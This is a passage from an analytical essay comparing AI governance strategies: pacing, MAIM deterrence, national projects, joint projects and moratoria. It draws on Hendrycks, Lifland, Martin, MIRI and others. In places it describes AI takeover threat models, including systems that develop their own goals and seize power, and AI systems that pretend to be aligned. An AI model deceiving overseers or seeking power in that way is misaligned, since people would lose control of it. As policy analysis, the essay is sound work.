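His plan has three parts. Every leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, and Anthropic promised to do this on its own. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

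An American lead is as important to him as before. He still wants to keep advanced chips from China, stop smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible". He believes these measures could widen it significantly over the next three to five years. He would now use some of that lead to go more slowly, but he says explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

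In *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), an article carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang sees a contradiction in Amodei asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Amodei could answer that a country negotiates better from a strong position. But the more he succeeds in widening the US lead, the harder it may be to convince China that the US wants to slow down for everyone's safety.

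The lead also limits how long democracies can slow down without China. If American companies delayed their progress by $D$ months and Chinese companies kept making a fraction $f$ of their usual progress, the US would stay ahead only while

$$fD < 6.5.$$

Chinese progress would have to fall to about 54% of its usual rate for a one-year delay, and to about 27% for a two-year delay. Chinese developers' heavy reliance on American work makes such a slowdown more plausible. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the US so closely. It concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

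In November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. He proposed laws that would make a company wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are very uncertain, but the waiting period alone would still provide much less than the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for in September, unless regulators lengthened it considerably.

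Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would reverse Amodei's order by having the US pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The US would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and it would then go as slowly as it could without losing.

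## The case for deterrence between rival projects

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much of its lead the US should give up to slow down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that the US could use its lead to build superintelligence, because they expect rivals to sabotage the project first. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.) The threat of sabotage is the basis of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which they want governments to turn into a stable form of deterrence.

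### Three rejected strategies

Under a strategy of no restraint, AI companies would not have to run safety tests, and could sell chips to anyone who could pay and release their models openly. Its supporters argue that rules would help China win and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in some areas, including biological weapons, and reject this strategy because it would give terrorists and hostile states access to dangerous capabilities.

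Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it. Each side would also suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work unless the halt could be verified, and some states would break the agreement unless they faced a threat of force. They hope that deterrence can eventually provide the inspections and enforcement needed to deal with the last two problems.

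The third strategy Hendrycks and colleagues reject is a government-led monopoly. In late 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. They reply that satellites could easily spot such a project and that China wouldn't just wait for it to finish. A plan for monopoly assumes that rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of extinction, when they could still prevent it.

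This objection applies to Forethought's coalition of democracies almost as much as to an American project, since China might be outside both. It is much weaker against a joint project that includes China, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't discuss that case.

### How deterrence is supposed to work

The argument starts with what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely on their own. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, distinguishes this from current practice, in which AI assists human researchers. A recursion could turn a small lead into a huge one. If automated research ran at ten times the usual speed, a state with a six-month head start would make five years of ordinary progress before its rival began.

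A government that sees a rival preparing to build superintelligence has reason to fear two outcomes. If the rival keeps control of the superintelligence, it might develop weapons that overcome even nuclear deterrence, and the government could not rely on any promise to use them peacefully. If the rival loses control, the AI threatens everyone.

The government therefore threatens to disable its rival's project. It can start with minor interference and escalate if the rival carries on, which gives the rival several chances to stop. Because the rival expects to lose its project before finishing it, it decides not to attempt a recursion. Both states can still develop AI in ways that neither considers a bid for dominance.

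Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but that example is not very reassuring. The US and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so threats alone had not been enough. Iran, unlike the US, China and Russia, also had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

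Hendrycks and colleagues make both a prediction that rivals will behave this way and a recommendation that governments should help the arrangement last. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two and estimates the chance that the prediction is right. He makes three assumptions about an American lead:

- China expects that American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless (70%).
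- If so, China interferes enough to delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If so, the US backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Together these give

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 25\%.$$

These are one researcher's rough judgements, but they show how an outcome that depends on several plausible steps can still be unlikely. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so the Chinese government might notice the danger too late. It might also expect to copy or steal American advances quickly enough to stay close, and so see no need to attack.

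### Measures to keep it stable

States could carry out sabotage without any agreement, but they might misread each other and start a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* and the later reply recommend several precautions:

- Governments explain which AI projects they would consider a threat and how their responses would escalate, so that nobody mistakes limited interference for the start of a war.
- They keep talking as the technology changes, and revise these red lines when necessary.
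- They keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, which might not respond to threats.
- They build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- They avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals conclude they have to act early.
- They use inspections, checks on the location of chips and eventually AI-assisted monitoring to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

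Some of these measures are the opposite of what a national project would need. Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to protect their secrets much better, while Delaney points out that someone who prefers deterrence should want them to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what the laboratories are doing. Because security takes years to build, a government can't put off the choice between racing and deterrence for very long.

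Weak security also raises the risk of misuse. Barnett and Scher rate this risk Low, but they assume that projects can keep out terrorists even if they can't keep out foreign spies. It isn't clear that such a middle level of security exists, or that a project could maintain it as AI improved both attack and defence.

### What the argument assumes about alignment

A rival has a reason to act whether or not the leading state can align its AI. Let $p$ be the probability that the leading state keeps control, $D$ the harm to the rival from domination, and $L$ the harm from an AI that nobody controls. If the rival does nothing, its expected harm is

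$$pD + (1-p)L.$$

$p$ makes no difference when $D$ and $L$ are equal. Delaney takes roughly this view of China's position, since a takeover by misaligned AI would be no better for China than American dominance.

The two harms may not be equal, however. Domination could end the Communist Party's rule and still leave most Chinese people alive. Suppose that $D$ is 60, $L$ is 100 and the cost of sabotage, including the risk of war, is 70. (These numbers are invented.) If sabotage were certain to work, the rival should act only when

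$$60p + 100(1-p) > 70,$$

which means when $p$ is below 75%. A rival with more confidence than that in the leading state's alignment methods would accept domination rather than risk war.

The argument therefore doesn't depend on how hard alignment is, as long as domination alone would be bad enough to justify the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues believe it would be, because states put their own survival first. Allies of the leading state may fear domination less. Britain might tolerate a superintelligence that obeyed the American government, but it has as much to lose as China from one that obeyed nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be gravely concerned about a recursion for this reason, so more countries would have a motive to interfere if alignment were harder.

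Hendrycks and colleagues expect a recursion at full speed to end in loss of control by default, because problems would appear faster than people could correct them. Their case for deterrence doesn't depend on a prediction this strong. Hendrycks and Khoja claim only a heightened risk that nobody could control the result, and a rival has to take that risk seriously even if it thinks success is more likely.

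Alignment difficulty matters more to the state deciding whether to race, which is hardest to deter when its leaders think alignment is easy. Leaders who expect to lose control of the AI have little to gain from racing, just as they would from cheating on a halt, so a mild threat may be enough to stop them. If they expect the AI to obey them, they would give up a real chance of dominance by holding back, and only a severe and believable threat would stop them.

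Alignment also affects whether anyone should want this kind of deterrence. Delaney compares three outcomes: deterrence leads to a nuclear war, deterrence succeeds and the US and China slow down together, or China does nothing and the US races ahead. Suppose deterrence carries a 20% chance of nuclear war, such a war would be as bad as a failure of alignment, and a future shared with China would be as good as one dominated by the US. Deterrence is then the better choice only if

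$$0.8\,a_{\text{slow}} > a_{\text{race}},$$

where $a_{\text{slow}}$ and $a_{\text{race}}$ are the chances of solving alignment with and without the slowdown. If racing offers a 10% chance, slowing down only has to raise it above 12.5%. If racing already offers a 90% chance, no slowdown can improve it enough. The recommendation thus depends heavily on alignment difficulty, although the prediction that rivals will threaten each other mostly doesn't.

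### Room for a joint project

Hendrycks and colleagues allow for a shared attempt at superintelligence, but only at the end of their plan. They imagine that economic growth and better relations between the great powers could eventually make a slow recursion possible under multilateral supervision. Participating states would accept very little risk and negotiate how to share the benefits.

This could be a joint project, but several governments could also supervise a project run by one of them, or each could run its own and let the others inspect it. Hendrycks and colleagues don't describe an institution for the purpose or say how much evidence of safety it would need before starting. Their plan resembles MIRI's in one respect, since states would cooperate on building superintelligence only after a period of keeping each other from building it.

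### Can rivals see the red line?

The most systematic criticism is *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by MIRI that presents its author's views rather than the institute's. It tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The table pairs the problems the essay identifies with the closest answers in Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, which also responds to other critics.

| Condition | Problem for MAIM | Reply |
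|---|---|---|
| A state can't get what it wants without crossing the red line | A recursion comes so late that little time remains to respond | Most projections allow months or years between recursion and superintelligence |
| Rivals can monitor the line | Even developers can't reliably predict what their models will be able to do | Lax security lets spies see a lot now, and inspections could add to this later |
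| Rivals can communicate the line clearly | AI takes over research gradually, so there is no obvious moment to act | Ambiguous threats can deter, and talks can make them clearer |
| The threat is within the rival's power | Sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it | Large AI projects are vulnerable, and protecting them is slow and expensive |
| The rival seems willing to act | Open attacks could lead to war | Governments already prepare such operations, and their survival would be at stake |
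| The cost is greater than the possible gain | A delay is a small price for world dominance | Threats can still slow a project and make risky methods less attractive |
| The other state responds to costs | Fear or ambition could lead leaders to gamble | Nuclear deterrence has worked even when its assumptions were under strain |

Visibility is the most serious of these problems and the main objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold's guest commentary for AI Frontiers. Barnett and Scher think rivals can probably see a lot at present but warn that this could change. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a government might watch a project closely and still be unable to judge how dangerous it is.

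Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. The MIRI essay objects that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to respond to a violation that it needs inspections to detect. The plan may not be entirely circular, since spies could provide enough evidence for a first demand, and each concession could make the next violation easier to detect. But this would be a slow way to build trust if AI was advancing quickly.

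A state could also approach a recursion in small steps, none of which seemed serious enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a deterrent doesn't need an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out exactly how devastating such an attack would have to be.

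That example supports only part of their case. Ambiguity may discourage a state from going near the line, but it doesn't help the other state decide whether anyone has crossed it. A government would quickly notice a nationwide power failure, but it might spend months arguing about whether a rival's AI systems were doing 80% or 100% of the research. It could be too late to act by the time it was certain, but acting too soon might start a war over an ordinary commercial project.

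### Would a determined state stop?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether even a believable threat would work. A state that gives in loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would suffer from sabotage, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that continued its project would also face rising pressure and have to spend heavily on protecting it. Their better answer is that threats should target especially dangerous activities, such as a recursion in which AI systems develop better AI systems. A state that avoided those activities could keep the rest of its AI industry, so it would lose much less by giving in than Rehman and colleagues suppose.

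This answer makes the visibility problem harder to solve, because a narrow red line is harder to check than a broad one. The MIRI essay would move the line much earlier, perhaps to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Rivals could then see violations more easily, but a state that complied would have to give up far more, and the RAND objection would regain much of its force.

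The MIRI essay distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the state suffer even if the project succeeds. Denial is usually more stable because it gives the other side less reason to escalate. But if sabotage can only delay a project, the deterring state may have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which raises the risk of war.

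Tabletop exercises, in which people play out an imagined crisis, provide a little evidence on this. In the exercises the essay describes, the US and China often sabotaged each other covertly, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. The essay calls this a limited sample, and players in a game don't face real wars. Still, the results suggest that deterrence might gain time for alignment research even if it can't prevent superintelligence.

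A state can also deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China could reasonably prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The US could encourage this by promising massive retaliation, protecting its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call that strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than threats of sabotage without agreed red lines.

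Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from racing to superintelligence. They argue that rivals would fear each other's projects, and might attack them by mistake, even if nobody had proposed a theory of deterrence. They also reject Rehman and colleagues' charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", because in their view it defends a state against someone else's attempt at total dominance.

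This is a good reply to supporters of a national project, who would face the same dangers without agreed ways to limit them. It is less effective against supporters of a verified halt or a joint project that includes the main rivals, because their plans are meant to end the race. These supporters would have to show that states would agree to such a plan, but if states did agree, deterrence would no longer be the obvious choice.

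Two of the RAND commentators have since explored other approaches. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the US should prepare to withstand whatever happens rather than try to win the race or slow it down. Resilience would help against a rival with better weapons, but it seems much less useful against a superintelligence that nobody controls.

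### From threats to shared control

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to verified agreements. Rivals that can disrupt each other's projects have a reason to negotiate, and inspections could gradually replace some of the spying. They also accept that states might need earlier red lines if a recursion turned out to be too close to superintelligence.

That brings them closer to MIRI than the two groups' rankings suggest, since MIRI's treaty also relies on force as a last resort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that countries in a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. With earlier red lines and inspections, the two groups would mainly disagree about how much AI development to allow in the meantime.

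A 2026 proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence combines the threat of sabotage with a joint project similar to MAGIC. An international organisation would gather the bulk of the world's most advanced computing power in a few secure facilities and develop AI there. Every member state could monitor the work and disable it if it became dangerous, which is also meant to stop the organisation from becoming a tyranny. European countries could start the coalition and announce in advance what kinds of AI development elsewhere would lead them to intervene.

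Gathering the computers in one place would make them easier to watch, and the arrangement would protect members from each other better than a promise could. But states would first have to agree to give up most of their own advanced computing, as they would under MAGIC. Because every member could stop the project, a single government could also shut it down over a false alarm, or threaten to do so whenever it wanted a larger share of the benefits.

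## A comparison that varies alignment difficulty

Most of the plans described so far start from a view of how hard alignment is and then recommend a strategy. Martin and colleagues instead combine the ten-level scale of alignment difficulty with different guesses about when transformative AI will arrive, and ask which of three strategies would be best in each case. They thought AI policy debates focused too much on the extremes, where alignment is nearly impossible or happens almost by itself, and wanted to know what governments should do in between.

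### The three strategies

Cooperative Development is a strategy of regulating AI companies and keeping the more trustworthy ones ahead. Its supporters expect dangerous AI to spread eventually and want to use the time before then well. The leading developers would use their aligned systems to strengthen cyberdefences, counter engineered viruses, help align other AI systems, and do economically valuable work that misaligned AI might otherwise take over. People would keep control of important decisions for as long as possible.

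Martin and colleagues name several supporters, who disagree about how much the government should do. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants mostly private development of defensive technology. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagines a responsible developer building defences for the government. The list also includes Anthropic, but Amodei's coalition of democracies has a lot in common with the next strategy, so the categories are loose.

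Strategic Advantage is a national project, possibly shared with allies, in which governments nationalise the leading AI companies, formally or in practice. Elected governments are supposed to hold the project accountable. The two main examples are Aschenbrenner and the economist Samuel Hammond, who mostly predicts that governments will centralise AI because the alternative is destructive misuse.

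A Global Moratorium slows or stops the development of AI above a certain level of capability by limiting large training runs or sales of advanced chips. It is meant to be temporary and to gain time. Governments could agree in advance on what would trigger it, such as AI that can fully automate AI research, or the first time a misaligned AI deliberately kills someone. Martin and colleagues place both MIRI and *A Narrow Path* in this category. The category includes slowdowns, so it is somewhat broader than the halt in MIRI's treaty.

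### How the grid works

The grid's two axes are alignment difficulty and time until transformative AI, which is roughly AGI. Timelines are short if they are less than 5 years, medium at 5 to 20 years and long at more than 20.

To compare strategies, Martin and colleagues first rank their priorities. The first is to avoid human extinction and any permanent future with more suffering than flourishing. The second is to avoid a permanent authoritarian order, even one in which most people's lives are worth living. The third is to leave room for moral and political progress, so they would rather not make even a fairly good set of values permanent. They leave faster medical progress and greater wealth off the list, but they count the delay of such benefits among a moratorium's drawbacks.

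The grid rests on two large assumptions. The first is that all three strategies are feasible in principle. This means China might negotiate in good faith, and governments could coordinate a slowdown, especially after a clear warning. It also means companies might make an honest effort to follow testing rules, and malicious groups wouldn't always overtake the large projects. Several of the earlier documents reject part of this assumption. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, don't think rivals would let a national project finish.

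The second assumption is that the reader starts out indifferent between the strategies, which isolates the effect of difficulty and timing. The grid therefore shows which way each variable should move someone's opinion from wherever it starts. Someone who thinks Strategic Advantage would lead to a world war should still dislike it less if alignment is easy and time is short, but may never come to favour it.

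### Reading the grid

The original grid is a colour-coded image. The table below reconstructs it from the written explanation, which describes some combinations only roughly. Extremely short timelines have a separate column because the recommendation changes there.

| Alignment difficulty | Two or three years | Otherwise under 5 years | 5–20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Possibly Global Moratorium | Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
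| 4–7 | Probably Global Moratorium | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger oversight, or Strategic Advantage at levels 5–6 | Cooperative Development |
| 8–10 | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium up to about 10 years, then unclear | Cooperative Development |

With more than twenty years to go, Martin and colleagues favour Cooperative Development at every level of alignment difficulty, because regulators would have time to learn, defensive technology could spread through society, and alignment research would have longer to succeed. Even if alignment is very hard, they think it may be too early to campaign for a moratorium, because advocates would use up their political influence long before the dangerous period.

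On medium timelines, the answer is the same if alignment is easy, for much the same reasons. A national project at this stage would speed up AI and worsen relations with rivals without securing a lead any sooner. At moderate difficulty the choice is less clear, because AI systems may pretend to be aligned and regulators would have to act on ambiguous evidence. Ordinary technology regulation might be inadequate, but governments would still have time to design something better. At levels 5 and 6, Martin and colleagues see more reason for nationalisation, since regulation might never make private companies careful enough.

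If transformative AI is less than five years away and alignment is easy, the main danger is that powerful systems will spread to people who misuse them. Short timelines favour attackers, because a defence such as better cybersecurity helps only after many organisations have adopted it, usually voluntarily, while an attacker needs just one working weapon. Strategic Advantage reduces the danger by keeping the technology inside a single project.

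A single project also helps with moderately hard alignment, because it can devote as much research to the problem as it chooses, whereas Cooperative Development has to make many companies meet a standard that nobody can measure well. But a project in a race is under pressure to cut corners, which becomes more dangerous as alignment gets harder. Somewhere in the middle of the difficulty scale, a moratorium becomes the better choice.

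From level 8 upwards, it doesn't matter who builds transformative AI, because any such system would develop its own goals and try to take power. Martin and colleagues call further progress in this case a "suicide race". The main task for researchers is then to show convincingly that nobody can control these systems, while governments mainly need to stop everyone from building them.

The paper argues that extremely short timelines make a moratorium more attractive, even if alignment is easy. Its example is 2027, two or three years after it was written. It predicts that transformative AI will invent at least some weapons that are hard to defend against, and with so little warning the world would not have adapted. It rules out Cooperative Development in this case because states and companies would have too much to gain by racing or breaking the rules.

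### Changing strategy later

The recommended strategy also changes as the expected date of transformative AI approaches, even if the forecast and the estimate of alignment difficulty stay the same. Suppose that in December 2024 someone expected transformative AI at the end of 2034 and put alignment at level 2. With ten years left, the grid points to Cooperative Development. By 2030, with less than five years left, it points to Strategic Advantage, and perhaps two years later to a moratorium.

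The first of these changes is fairly easy. Martin and colleagues consider Cooperative Development the most flexible strategy, since governments could tighten its rules into a moratorium or take over the leading companies. They say moving from Strategic Advantage to either of the others is much harder, because the race would have damaged trust between the major powers. Someone who followed the grid year by year would therefore join a race shortly before they needed to leave it.

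This doesn't mean governments should begin with a moratorium ten years early. A country that had spent five years on Cooperative Development would have better defences and institutions than one starting from nothing, so it might not need to change strategy. But the grid treats each combination as a fresh choice, and a government that expected to need a moratorium eventually would have a strong reason to avoid the race in between.

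A moratorium could also be hard to leave, because if chips kept improving while AI research stood still, developers could make a sudden jump once the restrictions ended. Martin and colleagues think a careful, gradual exit to Cooperative Development might still work, but they see no practical way to go from a moratorium to Strategic Advantage.

### Where the explanation is inconsistent

The written account of the grid ties Strategic Advantage to easier alignment in one place, but in another it favours the strategy on fairly short timelines "as alignment gets harder". Both statements can be true if they compare the strategy with different alternatives. Harder alignment strengthens the case for a central project over a set of regulated companies, but it also strengthens the case for a moratorium over a central project. Strategic Advantage would then do best somewhere in the lower or middle part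 of the difficulty scale, though the text doesn't specify exactly where.

Another passage calls a moratorium the best approach on short timelines even when alignment is straightforward. Since short means under five years, this contradicts the recommendation of Strategic Advantage for the same case. The passage most likely refers to timelines as short as 2027, but taken literally, it would replace Strategic Advantage with a moratorium in the whole top row of short timelines.

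At difficulty 8 and above, the summary favours a moratorium if timelines are short or medium, which together cover twenty years. The fuller discussion mentions only timelines under about ten years. For timelines between ten and twenty years, then, even someone who agrees with MIRI about alignment can't tell which strategy the analysis supports.

The preference for Cooperative Development on long timelines is also odd at level 10, where alignment is impossible, so decades of extra research wouldn't help and waiting could only delay a permanent halt. This may be partly because Martin and colleagues use a different definition of "impossible" from the original scale. They describe a world where any system trained by deep learning becomes misaligned at superhuman capability. That is closer to level 9 on the original scale, where researchers need to replace deep learning. Waiting makes sense at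 that level because they might find a replacement over twenty years.

The assumption of indifference may also lead to double counting. The explanation recommends Cooperative Development partly because it has the fewest built-in risks and keeps other options open. Someone who began indifferent between the strategies would already have taken those advantages into account, along with whatever offset them. Counting them again would make the grid somewhat too favourable to Cooperative Development.

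### The order of feasibility

Martin and colleagues assume in the grid that each strategy could happen, and they rank the strategies' feasibility separately. They define feasibility as how easily people working on AI governance could persuade the relevant governments and companies to adopt a strategy. They rank Cooperative Development first, Strategic Advantage second and the Global Moratorium last. This ranking doesn't measure how well a strategy would work once adopted.

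The evidence comes from the politics of late 2024. Governments had taken steps towards Cooperative Development, including reporting requirements, AI safety institutes in the US and UK, and international summits. Strategic Advantage had some support in Washington. The US was investing in domestic chip production, and a congressional commission had recommended an AGI project. A moratorium had public sympathy and the backing of some leading researchers but had made little progress in legislatures.

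The historical comparisons are less discouraging for a moratorium. Martin and colleagues say that countries have had partial success in restraining nuclear and chemical weapons, and more success with biological weapons and human cloning. They admit that AI differs in important ways, including that it keeps getting cheaper to develop.

They also report an argument by moratorium supporters that would weaken the ranking. Cooperative Development requires many competing companies to stay safe during rapid progress, and Strategic Advantage requires a government to solve alignment quickly while avoiding both war and tyranny. A moratorium mainly requires control of chips, for which export controls already provide a starting point. But this argument is about how hard each strategy would be to carry out, and a government could still refuse to adopt a moratorium even if it found it the simplest to administer.

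Martin and colleagues argue that if the risk of existential catastrophe from AI is even a few percent, nearly every government that cares about its citizens has a self-interested reason to sign a binding treaty. They describe the situation as an assurance game, which *The Manhattan Trap* calls a trust dilemma, so verification matters a great deal. AI could help with monitoring, but a moratorium might slow the development of AI systems for that purpose.

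Timing makes a moratorium even harder to adopt, because the need for one is greatest when AI is about to advance very quickly, and a treaty takes years to negotiate. Martin and colleagues think governments could get around this by acting early, while progress is still gradual, or by reacting together to a danger so obvious that none of them disputed it.

### Where a joint project would fall

Forethought's coalition of democracies fits reasonably well under Strategic Advantage, but none of the three strategies matches MAGIC. Under MAGIC, everyone outside the consortium would face a Global Moratorium. Inside the consortium, MAGIC has the main technical strength of Strategic Advantage, since one project can put as much effort into alignment as it wants. It also has the same weakness, because if that project goes wrong, no second one exists to fall back on.

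These similarities suggest a rough place for MAGIC on the grid, although Martin and colleagues don't give it one. It fits best when alignment is moderately difficult and timelines are perhaps five to fifteen years. Central control of research is valuable under those conditions. The main objection to Strategic Advantage there is that it starts a race with China, which a consortium that included China could avoid. If alignment is easy and time is plentiful, MAGIC would concentrate power for little benefit. On very short timelines, its members might not finish negotiating in time, because they would have to agree on ownership and profits as well as a ban. At difficulty level 8 and above, the consortium would resemble a moratorium combined with a research programme.

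An author's reply to a reader strengthens the case for including a joint project. The reader asked why anyone should expect American control of AGI to turn out better than Chinese control. The reply was that it probably would, but that the case for Strategic Advantage depends more on whether centralised development, by anyone, is better than letting powerful AI spread to malicious people. That reason supports a consortium at least as well as it supports the US, and a consortium wouldn't require the race.

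Feasibility counts against MAGIC, which needs the same ban as a moratorium plus an agreement on who runs the exception. It probably belongs near the bottom of the order, though the promise of shared benefits might persuade some countries to accept a ban they would otherwise refuse. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) use categories that suit this case better, comparing a non-proliferation regime, a verification-based regime and an International Monopoly. They conclude that it is too soon to say which is most feasible, but identify steps governments could take now that would be useful under all three.

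### Uncertainty and the half-successful moratorium

One commenter on the analysis objected that the grid makes the moratorium look worse than it is. The commenter argued that nobody knows how hard alignment is, and that a catastrophe from misaligned AI would be far worse than a delay. Even a modest chance of hard alignment should then favour a moratorium, unless the moratorium was reasonably likely to prevent good AI from ever being built. On this view, Cooperative Development is the right choice only for someone extremely confident that alignment is easy.

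The reader thought that Strategic Advantage required even more confidence. Its supporters have to be right about alignment and timing, expect to win the race, and believe that their own victory would be better for the world than their rival's. That last belief is not obviously true, because an aligned AI may not be ethical.

Martin and colleagues replied that each recommendation is meant for people who are certain of both the alignment difficulty and the timeline. They agreed that uncertainty changes the calculation a lot, and that a full model with probabilities would probably favour a moratorium more than the grid does, especially for people who take short timelines or hard alignment seriously.

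This is a large concession, since nobody has the certainty that the grid describes. It also means that people can't use the grid by averaging their guesses. Someone torn between level 2 and level 9 would get an average between 5 and 6, where Strategic Advantage is relatively strong, even though they don't think alignment is moderately hard. A national project would be a disaster at level 9, while a moratorium that worked would mostly waste time at level 2.

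The second half of the reply relied on that proviso. A government might attempt a moratorium and give up a lead it could have used to develop defences, and someone else might then build catastrophically misaligned AI. That outcome is as bad as the one the reader wanted to avoid. A "half-successful moratorium is the worst of all worlds" if alignment is feasible, because the most careful developers would probably slow down the most. The reply added that a moratorium is also less likely to be adopted than the other strategies, so campaigning for one isn't necessarily the safer choice.

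The warning is persuasive at the lower and middle levels of difficulty, where a careful developer with a lead could build AI that protects everyone else. It is much weaker at level 8 and above, where careful developers couldn't have built aligned defences in time anyway, so slowing them down loses little. A half-successful moratorium is therefore least dangerous in the cases where Martin and colleagues most clearly recommend trying one.

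The reply also combines two kinds of failure that have different consequences. If a campaign for a moratorium never persuades any government, AI development continues much as before, and the campaigners lose whatever they could have achieved with another strategy. Failure is dangerous after a moratorium is adopted, when some developers have stopped and others haven't. MIRI's off switch would reduce that danger by letting governments check, before giving up their own lead, whether their rivals could cheat.

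Another reader doubted that any moratorium could be more than half successful. This reader thought a ban on large training runs might gain a year or two, while researchers used small experiments to find algorithms that needed less compute. A complete moratorium would require governments to control personal computers worldwide. The first reader replied that compute would be harder to control than pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine used to make methamphetamine, but that the same kinds of enforcement would work.

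The second reader replied that some pseudoephedrine always gets through, and that with AI a single lapse could kill most of humanity. A single lapse could do that only if a small number of chips is enough to cause a catastrophe. The first reader expected many years to pass between the first superintelligence, which would cost billions of dollars to build, and one that could be built on a few consumer chips. The second reader thought that much weaker AI could already help a malicious person make a biological weapon. A ban on large training runs does little about weak models that people already have, so a moratorium could prevent superintelligence and still leave that danger in place.

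## Whether hard alignment favours a joint project or a halt

Martin and colleagues' grid favours a moratorium from level 8 upwards, but a joint project isn't one of its three strategies, so it can't be used to compare the two when alignment is hard. A strict joint project that includes both the US and China, such as MAGIC, is the easiest to compare with a halt, because it differs only in letting one developer continue.

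### From hard alignment to a halt

The argument for preferring the halt has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows how to align ASI.
2. Pooling the world's developers in one project removes the race between them but doesn't add the missing science.
3. A joint project that goes ahead and builds ASI will therefore lose control of it, as any other developer would.

Few writers in this comparison would dispute the first premise. Even Aschenbrenner calls the problem unsolved. But the premise, like ControlAI's similar claim, is consistent with any difficulty level from 4 upwards, because a problem that nobody can solve today might take five years or a hundred.

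The second premise depends much more on how hard alignment is. In a 2026 summary of its treaty, MIRI describes the race as a coordination problem in which nobody gains from building machines that go rogue, but AI has real benefits and no state wants to fall behind. A joint project would solve that problem, but the second premise is that there is also a scientific one, and that teams which don't know how to align a superintelligence won't learn how just by merging.

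Merging would still let competing projects take longer over each model, share what they found, and use safer designs without worrying about being overtaken. At levels 4–7, time and care may be most of what they lack, so the premise is too strong. It is much more plausible at levels 8 and above, where a patient team could do all the usual tests and still fail.

The conclusion applies only to a project that goes ahead without the science. It shows that a halt avoids this failure while it lasts, but not that a halt would end well.

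### MIRI's case against joint projects

MIRI's treaty paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, lists five approaches to the risk from AI: a joint global project, strict regulation, early help for defenders, racing ahead while slowing opponents, and preventing ASI until people are ready. MIRI's team rejects all but the last for the same reason: "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values". This first premise counts equally against every developer.

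The paper then answers nine objections to a halt, but neither it nor the 2026 conference version includes the objection that a joint project would be enough. MIRI's published case against joint projects is therefore very short, though two of the paper's answers to other objections are also relevant to such projects.

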